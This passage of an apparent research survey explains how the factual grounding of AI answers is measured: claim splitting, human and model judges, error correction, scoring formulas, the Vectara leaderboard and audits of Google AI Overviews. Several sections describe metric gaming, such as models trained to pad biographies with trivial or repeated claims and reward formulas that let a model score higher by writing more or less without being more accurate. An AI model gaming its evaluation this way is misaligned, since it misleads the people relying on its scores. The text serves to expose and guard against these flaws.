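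Metropolitansky and Larson used harder material, 396 long answers that Microsoft Copilot had written from web search results. They broke each sentence into details, labelled each detail as checkable or not, and recorded which details the extracted claims covered.

| Extractor | Claims tested | Claims the answer implies | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
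| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

A model assigned the labels, though the researchers agreed with 97% of its coverage judgments in a sample of 80 sentences. Claimify has the best balance, which is unsurprising because its developers designed the test. VeriScore almost never misrepresents an answer but misses nearly half of the checkable details. DnD, which splits sentences and adds context in a single step, captures the most checkable details but also includes much that nobody can check.

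Smaller manual checks also suggest that most extracted claims are faithful to the answer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), one of 410 claims misreported the answer and another 13 did not make sense on their own. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports extraction errors of all kinds in up to 8–12% of claims, based on 50 examples.

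Missed claims are the larger problem. *Peerify* (2026), a study of claim checking in peer reviews, compared five extractors against one reference list. An extractor called Fenice returned 739 claims and found 53.8% of the claims on the list, while Gemma returned 2,464 and found 76.2%. *Peerify* treats missed claims as less harmful than badly worded ones, because missed claims only reduce how much gets checked, whereas badly worded claims mislead the checker. That is true only if the missed claims are about as well supported as the rest, and an extractor that skips advice and vague sentences may be skipping the least supported parts of the answer.

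Splitting may not be worthwhile for short texts. Liu and colleagues tested it on single claims that came with their evidence. Checking each claim whole gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% after splitting with TriQua, 83.6% with VeriScore and 81.1% with RefChecker. Huang likewise found that the best checker's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 73.3% when GPT-4 split the claims first. Both tests rejected a claim if any part of it failed, so one mistake in splitting or checking was enough to reject a supported claim. In a long answer, though, splitting shows where the error is.

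### The same answers with different splitters

To isolate the effect of splitting, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, used seven decomposers to split the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models. They then scored all the claims against Wikipedia with the same checker. Five of the decomposers appear below; the other two closely resemble FActScore's.

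| Decomposer | Claims per biography | Average score, 12 models | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| CoNLL-U | 28.1 | 33.8% | 53.3% | 50.7% |
| FActScore | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| R-ND | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% |

The average score varies by 11 points across splitting methods, and GPT-4 drops from first place to third under PredPatt, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. But PredPatt splits poorly because it works from grammatical structure, turning a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil". With the other methods, the averages are within 2.3 points of each other and GPT-4 always comes first.

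The order of lower-ranked systems still changes with the decomposer. Alpaca 7B leads Vicuna 7B by 2.6 points under R-ND, which breaks sentences into single properties and relations, but trails by 0.3 under WiCE, which splits sentences the least. Part of this change may come from FActScore's formula, which penalises texts with fewer than ten claims, since WiCE finds only about 11 in an average Alpaca 7B biography. A gap of two or three points is therefore little evidence that one system is better if different decomposers produced the scores.

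WiCE and R-ND have the same average score although R-ND produces twice as many claims, so finer splitting did not consistently raise or lower scores. One reason is that some splitters repeat an error. FActScore's splitter often forms a claim by adding one detail to an earlier claim, so a wrong detail can appear in several claims. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding claims that the original sentence does not support, which raised the average score under FActScore's splitter from 35.3% to 38.0%.

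An overall score can also hide a splitter's effect on the verdicts. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), DyDecomp had a higher F1 score than the paper's own method on one dataset. But with DyDecomp's claims, the checker recognised 94% of the supported cases and only 8% of the unsupported ones. Increasing the size of the splitting model from 70 billion to 405 billion weights added only 0.23 points, while training an 8-billion-weight model for the task added 2.58.

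### Trivial and repeated claims

A system can improve its score without removing any unsupported claims by adding claims that are sure to pass. In the airline example, four of the twelve claims in Answer C were unsupported, a rate of 33%. Adding twelve obvious claims, such as that the airline operates flights, would lower the rate to 17%, but the traveller would still read the same four unsupported claims.

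Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how much obvious or repeated claims can raise a FActScore. They trained one version of the model Mistral 7B to write biographies full of obvious facts, and another to repeat easy ones. Ordinary Mistral biographies scored 54.0%, compared with 83.0% for the obvious ones and 78.0% for the repetitive ones.

Their remedy, Core, selects claims before anyone checks them. It never keeps two claims if one implies the other, and it gives each claim *c* a weight based on how surprising it is:

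*w*(*c*) = −log *P*(*c* | truisms)

The truisms are statements that hold for any subject of the text, such as "this person breathes". With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely given the truisms has a weight of about 0.01, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of about 4.6. Core picks the permitted set with the highest total weight.

The weights matter when claims overlap. For example, a sentence about Michael Collins yields "was a pilot", "was the Command Module Pilot" and a longer claim that adds Apollo 11 and 1969. Each longer claim implies the shorter ones, so only one can be kept. The weights favour the longest claim, which makes it possible to detect an error in the year that would be missed if only "was a pilot" were kept.

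With Core, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the obvious ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%, so padding no longer raised the score. But Core also discards useful claims. When Huang, DeLucia and colleagues applied it to MedScore's claims from the three hand-checked answers, it removed about a third of both the usable claims (from 28 to 19) and the unusable ones (from 11 to 7).

Claims can also be informative and distinct but irrelevant to the question. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, re-tested five ways of training models to be more accurate. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. One method rewards the model partly by *S*/(1 + *T*), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total. At 90% precision, ten claims score 0.82 and a hundred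 score 0.89, so the model can increase its reward by writing more without becoming more accurate. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies this method produced.

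## Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim

Once an answer has been split into claims, a judge has to decide whether the evidence supports each one. The judge may be a person, a small model trained for the task, or a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions. All of them make mistakes, and these can change a score by more than the difference between the systems being compared.

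### Three kinds of judge

A human judge reads the claim and the evidence and chooses a label, such as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Annotators follow written guidelines, rather than a cut-off, on how much inference to allow. Researchers measure other judges against human labels, but these contain errors and are slow and expensive to collect, so many studies use them only for a sample. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested automatic judges on FaithBench, a set of 750 summaries by ten language models. They found some mistaken human labels, and the annotators agreed poorly on borderline cases, including summaries that added true information that was not in the source article.

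An entailment model estimates whether one text, here the evidence, implies another, here a claim or a whole answer. The output is usually a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the cut-off. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, makes the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) and counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. Raising the cut-off would catch more unsupported claims but also reject more supported ones. The public version of HHEM has only 110 million weights and can run on an ordinary computer, so checking thousands of claims takes little computing power.

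MiniCheck, another family of entailment models, was trained on examples of unsupported text written by GPT-4, because labelled errors are scarce. Vectara keeps most details of HHEM's training confidential. SummaC, an older method, compares single sentences of the source with single sentences of the summary, which makes it hard to confirm a claim that depends on two passages, such as the one about pugs in the airline example.

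A prompted judge is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-5, that receives the claim, the evidence and a set of instructions. It usually returns a label, often with a reason. Its strictness depends on the wording of the instructions and how the model interprets them. It costs more than an entailment model but far less than human reviewers. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, spent about $2 on having one model split 26 answers into 466 claims and another judge the 373 that had citations. Verdicts can also vary between runs, and 10–14% of them changed when Cochran repeated identical requests.

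### How often judges agree with people

Tamber and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Vectara, compared judges on four sets of human-labelled summaries. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good summaries the judge passes and the share of bad ones it catches. Guessing scores 50%. The table shows results for judges that read each summary whole.

| Judge | Weights | Average of four sets | FaithBench |
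|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck, small version | 355 million | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| MiniCheck, large version | 7 billion | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| o3-mini, prompted | undisclosed | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | undisclosed | 77.4% | 62.5% |

Splitting the summaries into claims before checking them raised the small MiniCheck's average score to 68.8% and HHEM's to 67.1%, but lowered the large MiniCheck's to 71.2%. This may be because a small model benefits from having less to check at once, while a larger one loses context.

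FaithBench is deliberately hard for automatic judges, including HHEM and GPT-4o, because it uses articles whose summaries those judges had disagreed about. Even so, HHEM's result shows a typical failure. Its balanced accuracy and other scores together imply that it passed almost every summary and caught only about 8% of the bad ones.

Tamber and colleagues obtained much better results by showing the judge examples. Their method, FaithJudge, gives o3-mini nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them, before it judges the tenth. Balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. The judge caught 322 of 396 bad summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones. It also flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was adding true information that was not in the article, so even with examples it did not treat such additions consistently. The method works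 only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated.

Better judging also changed the ranking of the ten models. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, Vectara's public leaderboard, which uses HHEM, ranked 16 in the opposite order to the human labels, while FaithJudge reversed six. Some of the leaderboard's 16 reversals may be due to its wider choice of articles.

Google's researchers checked their judges in a similar way when they revised FACTS Grounding, the test of answers about a single document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compares judgments from several models, using two versions of the instructions, with human ratings of 320 responses, of which 252 were rated grounded and 68 not.

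The researchers chose their judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising grounded responses and one for ungrounded ones. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a judge that labelled all 320 responses grounded would be right 78.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 44. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the new instructions, scored 65.3.

The precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report are enough to work out how many errors each judge made:

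| Judge and instructions | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly failed (of 252) | Share of all responses failed | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new | 33 | 42 | 23.4% | 75.9% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5, new | 46 | 69 | 35.9% | 71.6% | 65.2 |
| GPT-5, old | 19 | 18 | 11.6% | 79.1% | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o, old | 20 | 29 | 15.3% | 75.9% | 59.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old | 10 | 3 | 4.1% | 80.9% | 56.9 |
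| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old | 19 | 54 | 22.8% | 67.8% | 53.2 |

Human raters judged 21.3% of the responses ungrounded. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy in the table but missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the human rate only because it wrongly failed about as many responses as it wrongly passed. Human raters had passed 54 of the 73 responses it failed. A failure rate close to the human rate is therefore weak evidence that a model's individual verdicts are correct.

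The wording of the instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. Cheng and colleagues describe the new instructions as slightly modified, but the change tripled the share of responses that GPT-5 marked as failing. FACTS Grounding averages the verdicts of its judges. The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On these 320 responses, the average share failed would have risen from 14.1% to 29.7% between versions. Because the old judges were too lenient and the new ones are too strict, a lower score in the second version does not show that models have become less reliable.

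These judges gave one verdict on a whole response, so their error rates do not apply to checking separate claims. Judges can also do far better on an easier task. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and tested whether language models could find the errors he already knew of. The best judges reached an F1 score of 93%.

### When several judges make the same mistake

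A common safeguard is to ask several models about a claim and accept it if most of them agree. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested whether they do, using three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. It took claims that Wikipedia supports, changed a number or a name in each to make it false, and asked the models whether the claims were true without giving them any evidence.

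The models tended to accept the same false claims. All three accepted a claim with a wrong number 3.13 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and a claim with a wrong name 18.13 times as often. For example, if each model missed 10% of false claims independently, all three would miss the same claim 0.1% of the time. A factor of 18.13 would raise that to 1.8%. Getting another judgment whenever the models disagree would not catch these cases, because all three models accept the claim.

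When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference for each claim, the models no longer unanimously accepted any false claims. These references were guaranteed to contain the relevant fact, but retrieved passages may not contain it. With references from a basic keyword search, the panel still accepted fewer false claims than it had without evidence, but it also accepted fewer true ones. A judge of retrieval-grounded answers should therefore always see the evidence, even if several models already agree that a claim is true.

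Adding judges does not always help, even when they see the evidence. In Tamber and colleagues' test on FaithBench, a majority vote of four models, including o3-mini, had a balanced accuracy of 80.2%, compared with 84.0% for o3-mini alone.

Models may also favour their own writing, which is why Cheng and colleagues use judges from two companies. This bias does not always appear. When Tamber and colleagues had three models judge each other's responses, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, behind o3-mini, while the other two judges ranked Gemini first.

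### Cochran's comparison of passage retrieval with a wiki

Cochran's study shows how a fault in the judging can produce a convincing but false result. It compared two systems that answered the same 13 questions about 24 research papers. One system retrieved passages once for each question. The other browsed a wiki that a model had compiled from the papers in advance. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the answers for both systems.

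Cochran registered three predictions before any judge scored an answer, but 77 minutes after the wiki system had started answering. The predictions were that the wiki would be better at combining papers, that retrieval would be at least as good at grounding single facts, and that the wiki would take many resources to build but few to use. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored each answer from 1 to 10 on four criteria, without being told which system had produced it.

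On the four questions that tested synthesis, the wiki led by 6.6 points for connecting papers but by only 1.6 for organisation, short of the registered threshold of 2. The prediction about cost failed because the wiki system processed about 21 times as much text per question as the retrieval system did. The wiki's lead also depended on the retrieval system being simple. When Cochran had the retrieval system break each question into sub-questions, it closed about 94% of the gap in connecting papers.

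The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, disagreed about whether retrieval or the wiki gave better-grounded answers. On the three questions that tested this, GPT-5.4 scored retrieval 2 points higher and Gemini scored the wiki 0.7 points higher, so the prediction that retrieval would be better grounded held on the average of their scores. Over all 26 answers, the rank correlation between the two judges' groundedness scores was 0.04, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between their scores for connecting papers was 0.81.

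Cochran suggests that the difference lies in how concrete the criteria were. A judge can check whether an answer combines at least two papers, but has to form an overall impression of many claims to give a single groundedness score. Four criteria are too few to establish this explanation. The difference may also have arisen because Gemini scored the wiki's answers close to 10 on every criterion, which left little room to rank them.

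Cochran also checked the answers claim by claim, which was not in the registered plan. Claude Opus 4.7 split the answers into claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled each cited claim as supported, partial, contradicted or unsupported by the text it cited. In the first results, GPT-5.4 judged 34.1% of the retrieval system's cited claims unsupported, compared with 6.2% of the wiki's.

Two annotators then labelled 100 of the cited claims, 50 from each system, and their labels revealed an error in the scoring program, which had kept only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage. Retrieved passages were about 2,500 characters long and wiki excerpts about 430, so the error affected 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's 241. The program had marked 14 of the retrieval system's claims as unsupported when both annotators found support for them. For 13 of these, some of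 the claim's key terms appeared only in the text that had been cut.

Cochran had GPT-5.4 judge the same claims again with the full passages, which changed 57 of the 132 verdicts on retrieval claims. A repeat with the cut still in place changed only 19. Testing the scorer for consistency would therefore not have revealed the problem. The corrected results no longer have a clear winner:

| Measure | Retrieval | Wiki |
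|---|---|---|
| Cited claims judged unsupported, passages cut | 34.1% | 6.2% |
| Cited claims judged unsupported, full passages | 12.1% | 7.1% |
| Cited claims judged less than fully supported, full passages | 46.2% | 58.5% |
| All claims, counting uncited ones as unsupported, full passages | 22.7% | 29.1% |
| Cited claims that each annotator called unsupported, sample of 50 per system | 16% and 16% | 6% and 10% |

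The wiki has a lower failure rate than retrieval if only cited claims labelled "unsupported" count as failures. Retrieval has the lower rate if partially supported claims also count, because GPT-5.4 labelled 51.0% of the wiki's cited claims as partially supported, compared with 31.1% of retrieval's. Retrieval also has the lower rate if uncited claims count as unsupported, because its answers cited a source for 88.0% of their claims, compared with 76.3% for the wiki's.

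The retrieval system cites passages from the original papers, whereas the wiki system cites pages that a model wrote about those papers. If a wiki page misreports a paper and the answer repeats the mistake, the claim still counts as supported.

The human labels also show how far to trust the corrected scorer. Cochran had decided in advance to accept it only if it agreed with the annotators on at least 70% of claims about whether they were supported, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.40. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for what chance would produce and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators called 78 and 82 of the 100 claims supported, so they would have agreed on about 68% by chance. They actually agreed on 94%, which gives

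kappa = (94 − 68) / (100 − 68) ≈ 0.81

With the cut passages, the scorer agreed with one annotator on 54 claims and with the other on 50. With full passages, it agreed on 69 and 65 claims respectively, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.33, so it still failed the test against each annotator. The annotators disagreed on six claims and did not settle them. If they had, the scorer would have agreed with the settled labels on between 64% and 70% of claims, so it might just have reached the first threshold.

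In all the remaining disagreements, the annotators called the claim supported and the scorer called it partial or occasionally contradicted, although they had the same definitions. By a standard test, the difference between the systems' unsupported rates was not statistically significant on either annotator's labels (p = 0.11 and 0.37). A test that Cochran had written into the analysis program beforehand gave p = 0.049 and 0.28, but it applies only to these claims, not to the systems in general. Cochran withdrew the original finding that the wiki's citations were more reliable.

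### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can estimate the true rate from the measured one. A false positive is a supported claim that the judge marks as unsupported, and a false negative is an unsupported claim that it passes. Let *u* be the true unsupported-claim rate, *s* the share of unsupported claims that the judge catches, and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The measured rate *m* is then

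*m* = *s* · *u* + *f* · (1 − *u*)

and solving for *u* gives

*u* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. It flags 80 + 90 = 170 claims, so the measured rate is 17% although the true rate is 10%. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10. More than half of the flagged claims are false alarms because supported claims outnumber unsupported ones nine to one.

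Judge errors also shrink the measured differences between systems. If a second system's true rate were 20%, the same judge would measure 24%, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as a gap of 7. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap times *s* − *f*.

With a weaker judge, the correction becomes large and uncertain. In the FACTS Grounding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly failed 33 of 68 ungrounded responses (48.5%) and wrongly failed 42 of 252 grounded ones (16.7%), so *s* − *f* is about 0.32. If it failed 25% of one system's responses and 30% of another's, the corrected rates would be about 26% and 42%. But the 48.5% figure comes from only 68 responses, and its 95% confidence interval is about 37% to 60%. Across that interval, the second system's corrected rate could be anywhere from 30% to 67%.

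The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new material as on the labelled sample. If Gemini 2.5 Flash failed only 10% of a system's responses, the formula would give a negative rate, a sign that the assumption is wrong. In Cochran's first run, the cut passages caused false alarms for one system and not the other, so using a single pair of error rates for both would have left the bias in place. The same problem can arise without a programming error if one model's style is harder for the judge to check. Replacing a judge has erased an apparent gap between two models. The safest approach is to have people label a random sample from each system and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each.

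### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara's leaderboard, which started in 2023, shows how a ranking can change while the headline measure keeps its name. Each language model summarises a set of articles, HHEM scores the summaries, and the hallucination rate is the share that score below the cut-off. This rate excludes refusals, but the leaderboard lists the answer rate beside it. As in retrieval-grounded answering, the model has to keep to a supplied text, but the task does not test retrieval.

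The original version used 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles. According to Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, a copy of the project's page from August 2025, Vectara calculated the rates from the 831 documents that every model had summarised. By then the top 44 models all had rates between 0.6% and 2.9%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 2.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 2.9%, a difference of about four summaries. If HHEM wrongly flagged even 2% of good summaries, false alarms would account for most of either model's score.

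Later in 2025, Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). About half are complex texts, such as technical manuals, and the subjects include law, medicine and finance. Most of the rates Vectara reported rose sharply, and the order of some models reversed.

| Model | Old articles, August 2025 | New articles |
|---|---|---|
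| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% or 4.9%, depending on reasoning setting | over 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 44th place to first, although Vectara had dropped some older models from the comparison. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model that Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25.

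Vectara attributes the higher rates to the harder articles. Its results partly support this, since rates on the new set were higher for long and complex articles than for short and simple ones. But the instructions also changed, and now tell models not to infer anything and to keep each summary within 20% of the article's length. The judge may also have changed, since the August 2025 list used HHEM-2.1, while *hallucination-leaderboard*, a 2026 page about the project by the software agency DEV.co, gives the version as HHEM-2.3.

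Several of the models with rates above 10% are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. They may add more unsupported material, or they may draw valid inferences that HHEM misclassifies as unsupported. Human labels for a sample of their summaries would distinguish between these explanations.

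## Turning verdicts into a score: denominators and penalties

To compare two systems, evaluators usually reduce the verdicts on each system's claims to a single score. The same verdicts can favour either system, depending on which claims the formula counts in the denominator and how much it deducts for an unsupported claim.

### Support precision and full support

Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer and *U* the number of other claims checked, including contradicted ones. Support precision is

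*S* / (*S* + *U*)

RAGAS, a widely used toolkit for evaluating retrieval-grounded answers, calls support precision "faithfulness" and takes the retrieved passages as the evidence. In the airline example, Answer A has a support precision of 2/2 (100%), Answer B 7/8 (87.5%) and Answer C 8/12 (67%). Full support is a yes-or-no measure, and an answer passes only if *U* = 0. A passes, while B and C fail, even though B has one unsupported claim and C has four.

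A ranks first on both measures, even though it gives the traveller only two of the ten facts needed. Unlike recall and F1, neither measure accounts for missing facts.

This omission matters most when developers train a model to maximise the score. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) gives the example of an answer with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence, which scores 2/3. Deleting the unsupported sentence raises the score to 1, the same as an answer with three supported sentences, so the model learns to write less.

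Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the claim's probability of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision. If *S* of an answer's *N* claims are supported and a new claim has probability *p* of being supported, adding it changes the expected precision from *S*/*N* to (*S* + *p*)/(*N* + 1), which is an improvement only if *p* > *S*/*N*. A claim that is 99% likely to be supported therefore lowers the expected precision of an answer that is at 100%, while a claim that is only 60% likely to be supported raises the expected precision of an answer that is at 50%.

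Full support becomes harder to achieve as answers get longer. If every claim had an independent 95% chance of being supported, an answer with three claims would be fully supported 86% of the time and one with 13 claims only 51%.

### Pooled and per-answer averages

There are two common ways to average support precision over many answers. A pooled rate combines the claims from all answers before dividing, so long answers count for more. A per-answer average calculates a rate for each answer first, then gives every answer equal weight. For the three airline answers, pooled precision is 17/22, or 77%, and the per-answer average is 85%.

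The forensic reports that Das and colleagues evaluated show how much this can matter. Three models each wrote one report on a public Android dataset and one on the phone whose records established no reportable facts. The table gives the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

| Model | Public dataset | Phone | Pooled | Average of the two reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 202 (12.9%) | 21 of 25 (84.0%) | 20.7% | 48.4% |
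| Gemini | 46 of 203 (22.7%) | 15 of 20 (75.0%) | 27.4% | 48.8% |
| Llama | 56 of 142 (39.4%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 40.7% | 69.7% |

Das and colleagues report pooled rates, which put Qwen almost seven points ahead of Gemini. Averaging each model's rates for its two reports reduces the lead to 0.4 points, because the short phone reports then count as much as the long ones. The pooled rate estimates how often a claim is wrong, while the average estimates how bad a typical report is. Neither supports a general ranking of the models, because each wrote only two reports and the phone case was a deliberate stress test.

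Llama's phone report also shows the effect of excluding claims. Das and colleagues excluded 17 of its 20 statements for having no factual substance, and the other three were unsupported. Keeping all 20 in the denominator would have given this report a rate of 15% instead of 100%. Llama's average would then have been 27.2%, the best of the three models instead of the worst. Excluding text that asserts nothing is reasonable, but readers need to know how much of the report the rate leaves out.

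### All claims, cited claims and assessable claims

Some claims have no citation, and others cite a document that the checker cannot open. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, a proposed standard for recording what an AI answer rests on, define separate rates for dealing with such claims. Let *N* be the number of claims evaluated, *N*₂ the number with full support, and *N*ₐ the number whose linked evidence a reviewer can open and assess. Then

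claim support rate = *N*₂ / *N*

assessment coverage = *N*ₐ / *N*

conditional support rate = *N*₂ / *N*ₐ

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, six of them fully supported, and the operator then blocks access to some of the evidence.

| Evidence the reviewer can open | Claim support rate | Assessment coverage | Conditional support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6/10 (60%) | 100% | 6/10 (60%) |
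| All except the documents linked to three failing claims | 6/10 (60%) | 70% | 6/7 (86%) |
| All except the documents linked to three supported claims | 3/10 (30%) | 70% | 3/7 (43%) |

Blocking the documents linked to failing claims raises the conditional rate by 26 points, even though the answer stays the same. It cannot raise the claim support rate, because those claims stay in its denominator. Ozturk and Aydiner therefore make the claim support rate their primary measure and require anyone who reports the conditional rate to report assessment coverage too. They have not yet applied these measures to a system.

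If the rate covers only cited claims, omitting a citation has the same effect as blocking a document. Counting uncited claims as unsupported was one of the changes that reversed the order of Cochran's two systems. In Das and colleagues' public case, 85 of Llama's 142 claims were supported, but none of the 135 citations it needed were valid. Its support precision is 60% if a checker may look for evidence anywhere in the records, and zero if each claim also needs a valid citation.

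Counting every claim has a drawback too, because a system loses points when the checker cannot read its evidence. This affected *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit that checked 98,020 claims in Google's search summaries against the full text of the pages they cited. It classed 11.0% of the claims as unsupported, including those that a cited page contradicted and those on which the cited pages disagreed. But it did not collect text from social media and video sites, and many of the unsupported claims came from summaries that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to 5.3%.

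Live data caused a similar problem. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because many of the searches were for weather forecasts. Google takes the forecasts from a live feed, and the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. Such claims are better called unassessable than unsupported.

### Oumi's study of Google's AI Overviews

Webb describes the best-known measurement of support in a consumer product, a study Oumi carried out at the request of the New York Times. Oumi sells tools for building AI models and used its own model as one of the judges.

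The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test language models. For each question, Oumi's program ran a Google search, retrying several times if no AI Overview appeared. It took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and downloaded the cited pages. Many of Google's citations link to a particular fragment of a page, and the program extracted that fragment. GPT-5 then judged whether the overview was correct by comparing it with SimpleQA's answer, and Oumi's model HallOumi++ judged whether the fragments supported each claim.

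Oumi kept only the overviews whose citations all pointed to fragments the program could find, which left 1,609 questions, or 37% of the original set. The exclusions ensured that the judge saw the text Google had pointed to, but overviews that cite whole pages may differ from the rest. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may also draw on other parts of the cited pages, or on pages it does not cite.

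Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026 with Gemini 3. The results for Gemini 3 were:

| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

The same overviews contained 4,876 claims, about three each, and 67% of them were supported. The product can therefore look 91% reliable when judged by its main answers, 67% by its individual claims or 39% by whole overviews. The title of Webb's post calls 50% of overviews untrustworthy, but the figure is 61% under Webb's own definition, which requires a trustworthy overview to be both correct and fully supported.

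About 68% of claims in correct overviews were supported, compared with about half in incorrect ones. In one incorrect overview, Google gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. According to the New York Times article, which appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), one of the three cited pages did not mention the opening date, another was inexact and the third gave both years.

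To compare the two Gemini models, Oumi used the 158 questions for which it had usable overviews and citations from both rounds.

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 94% |
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

The newer model was more often correct but less often fully supported. With only 158 questions, chance could easily explain the five-point gain in correctness but is less likely to explain the 14-point fall in full support. The New York Times reported the last row as the share of correct answers that lacked full support. According to Webb's figures, the percentages in that row are shares of all 158 answers, and as shares of the correct answers they would be 42% and 60%.

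Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson also criticised using one AI to grade another.

Errors in SimpleQA's answers could affect the 91% figure but not the 67%, because HallOumi++ compared claims with the cited text. Google prefers a version of SimpleQA with checked answers and about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by at most about three points.

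The objection about realistic searches is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had failed in a preliminary test.

Oumi checked the AI grader HallOumi by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. At three claims per overview, that is only about 75 claims, so the real error rates could be several points higher, though probably not high enough to explain why a third of all claims failed. The standard of support is a larger uncertainty, because HallOumi++ has labels such as "inferred" and "common knowledge", and Webb does not explain which of them count as supported.

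*Measuring Google AI Overviews* helps test these objections because it used popular searches from Google Trends, made between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Its judge was another AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 sampled claims. It found that 11% of claims were unsupported, a third of Oumi's 33%. But only 41.9% of overviews were fully supported, close to the 39% Oumi found both correct and fully supported.

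The overviews in this audit made about 13 claims each, compared with three in Oumi's study, so each had more chances to include an unsupported one. The audit also accepted support from anywhere on a cited page, whereas Oumi required it in the linked fragment. On more typical searches, a single claim is therefore more likely to have support than Oumi's figures suggest, but most overviews still contain at least one claim that fails the check.

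### A penalty for each unsupported claim

Another kind of score adds a point for each supported claim and deducts λ points for each unsupported one:

score = *S* − λ*U*

The penalty weight λ is the number of supported claims that one unsupported claim cancels. In the airline example, A scores 2, B scores 7 − λ and C scores 8 − 4λ.

| λ | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 8 | C |
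| 1/3 | 2 | 6.67 | 6.67 | B and C |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | B |
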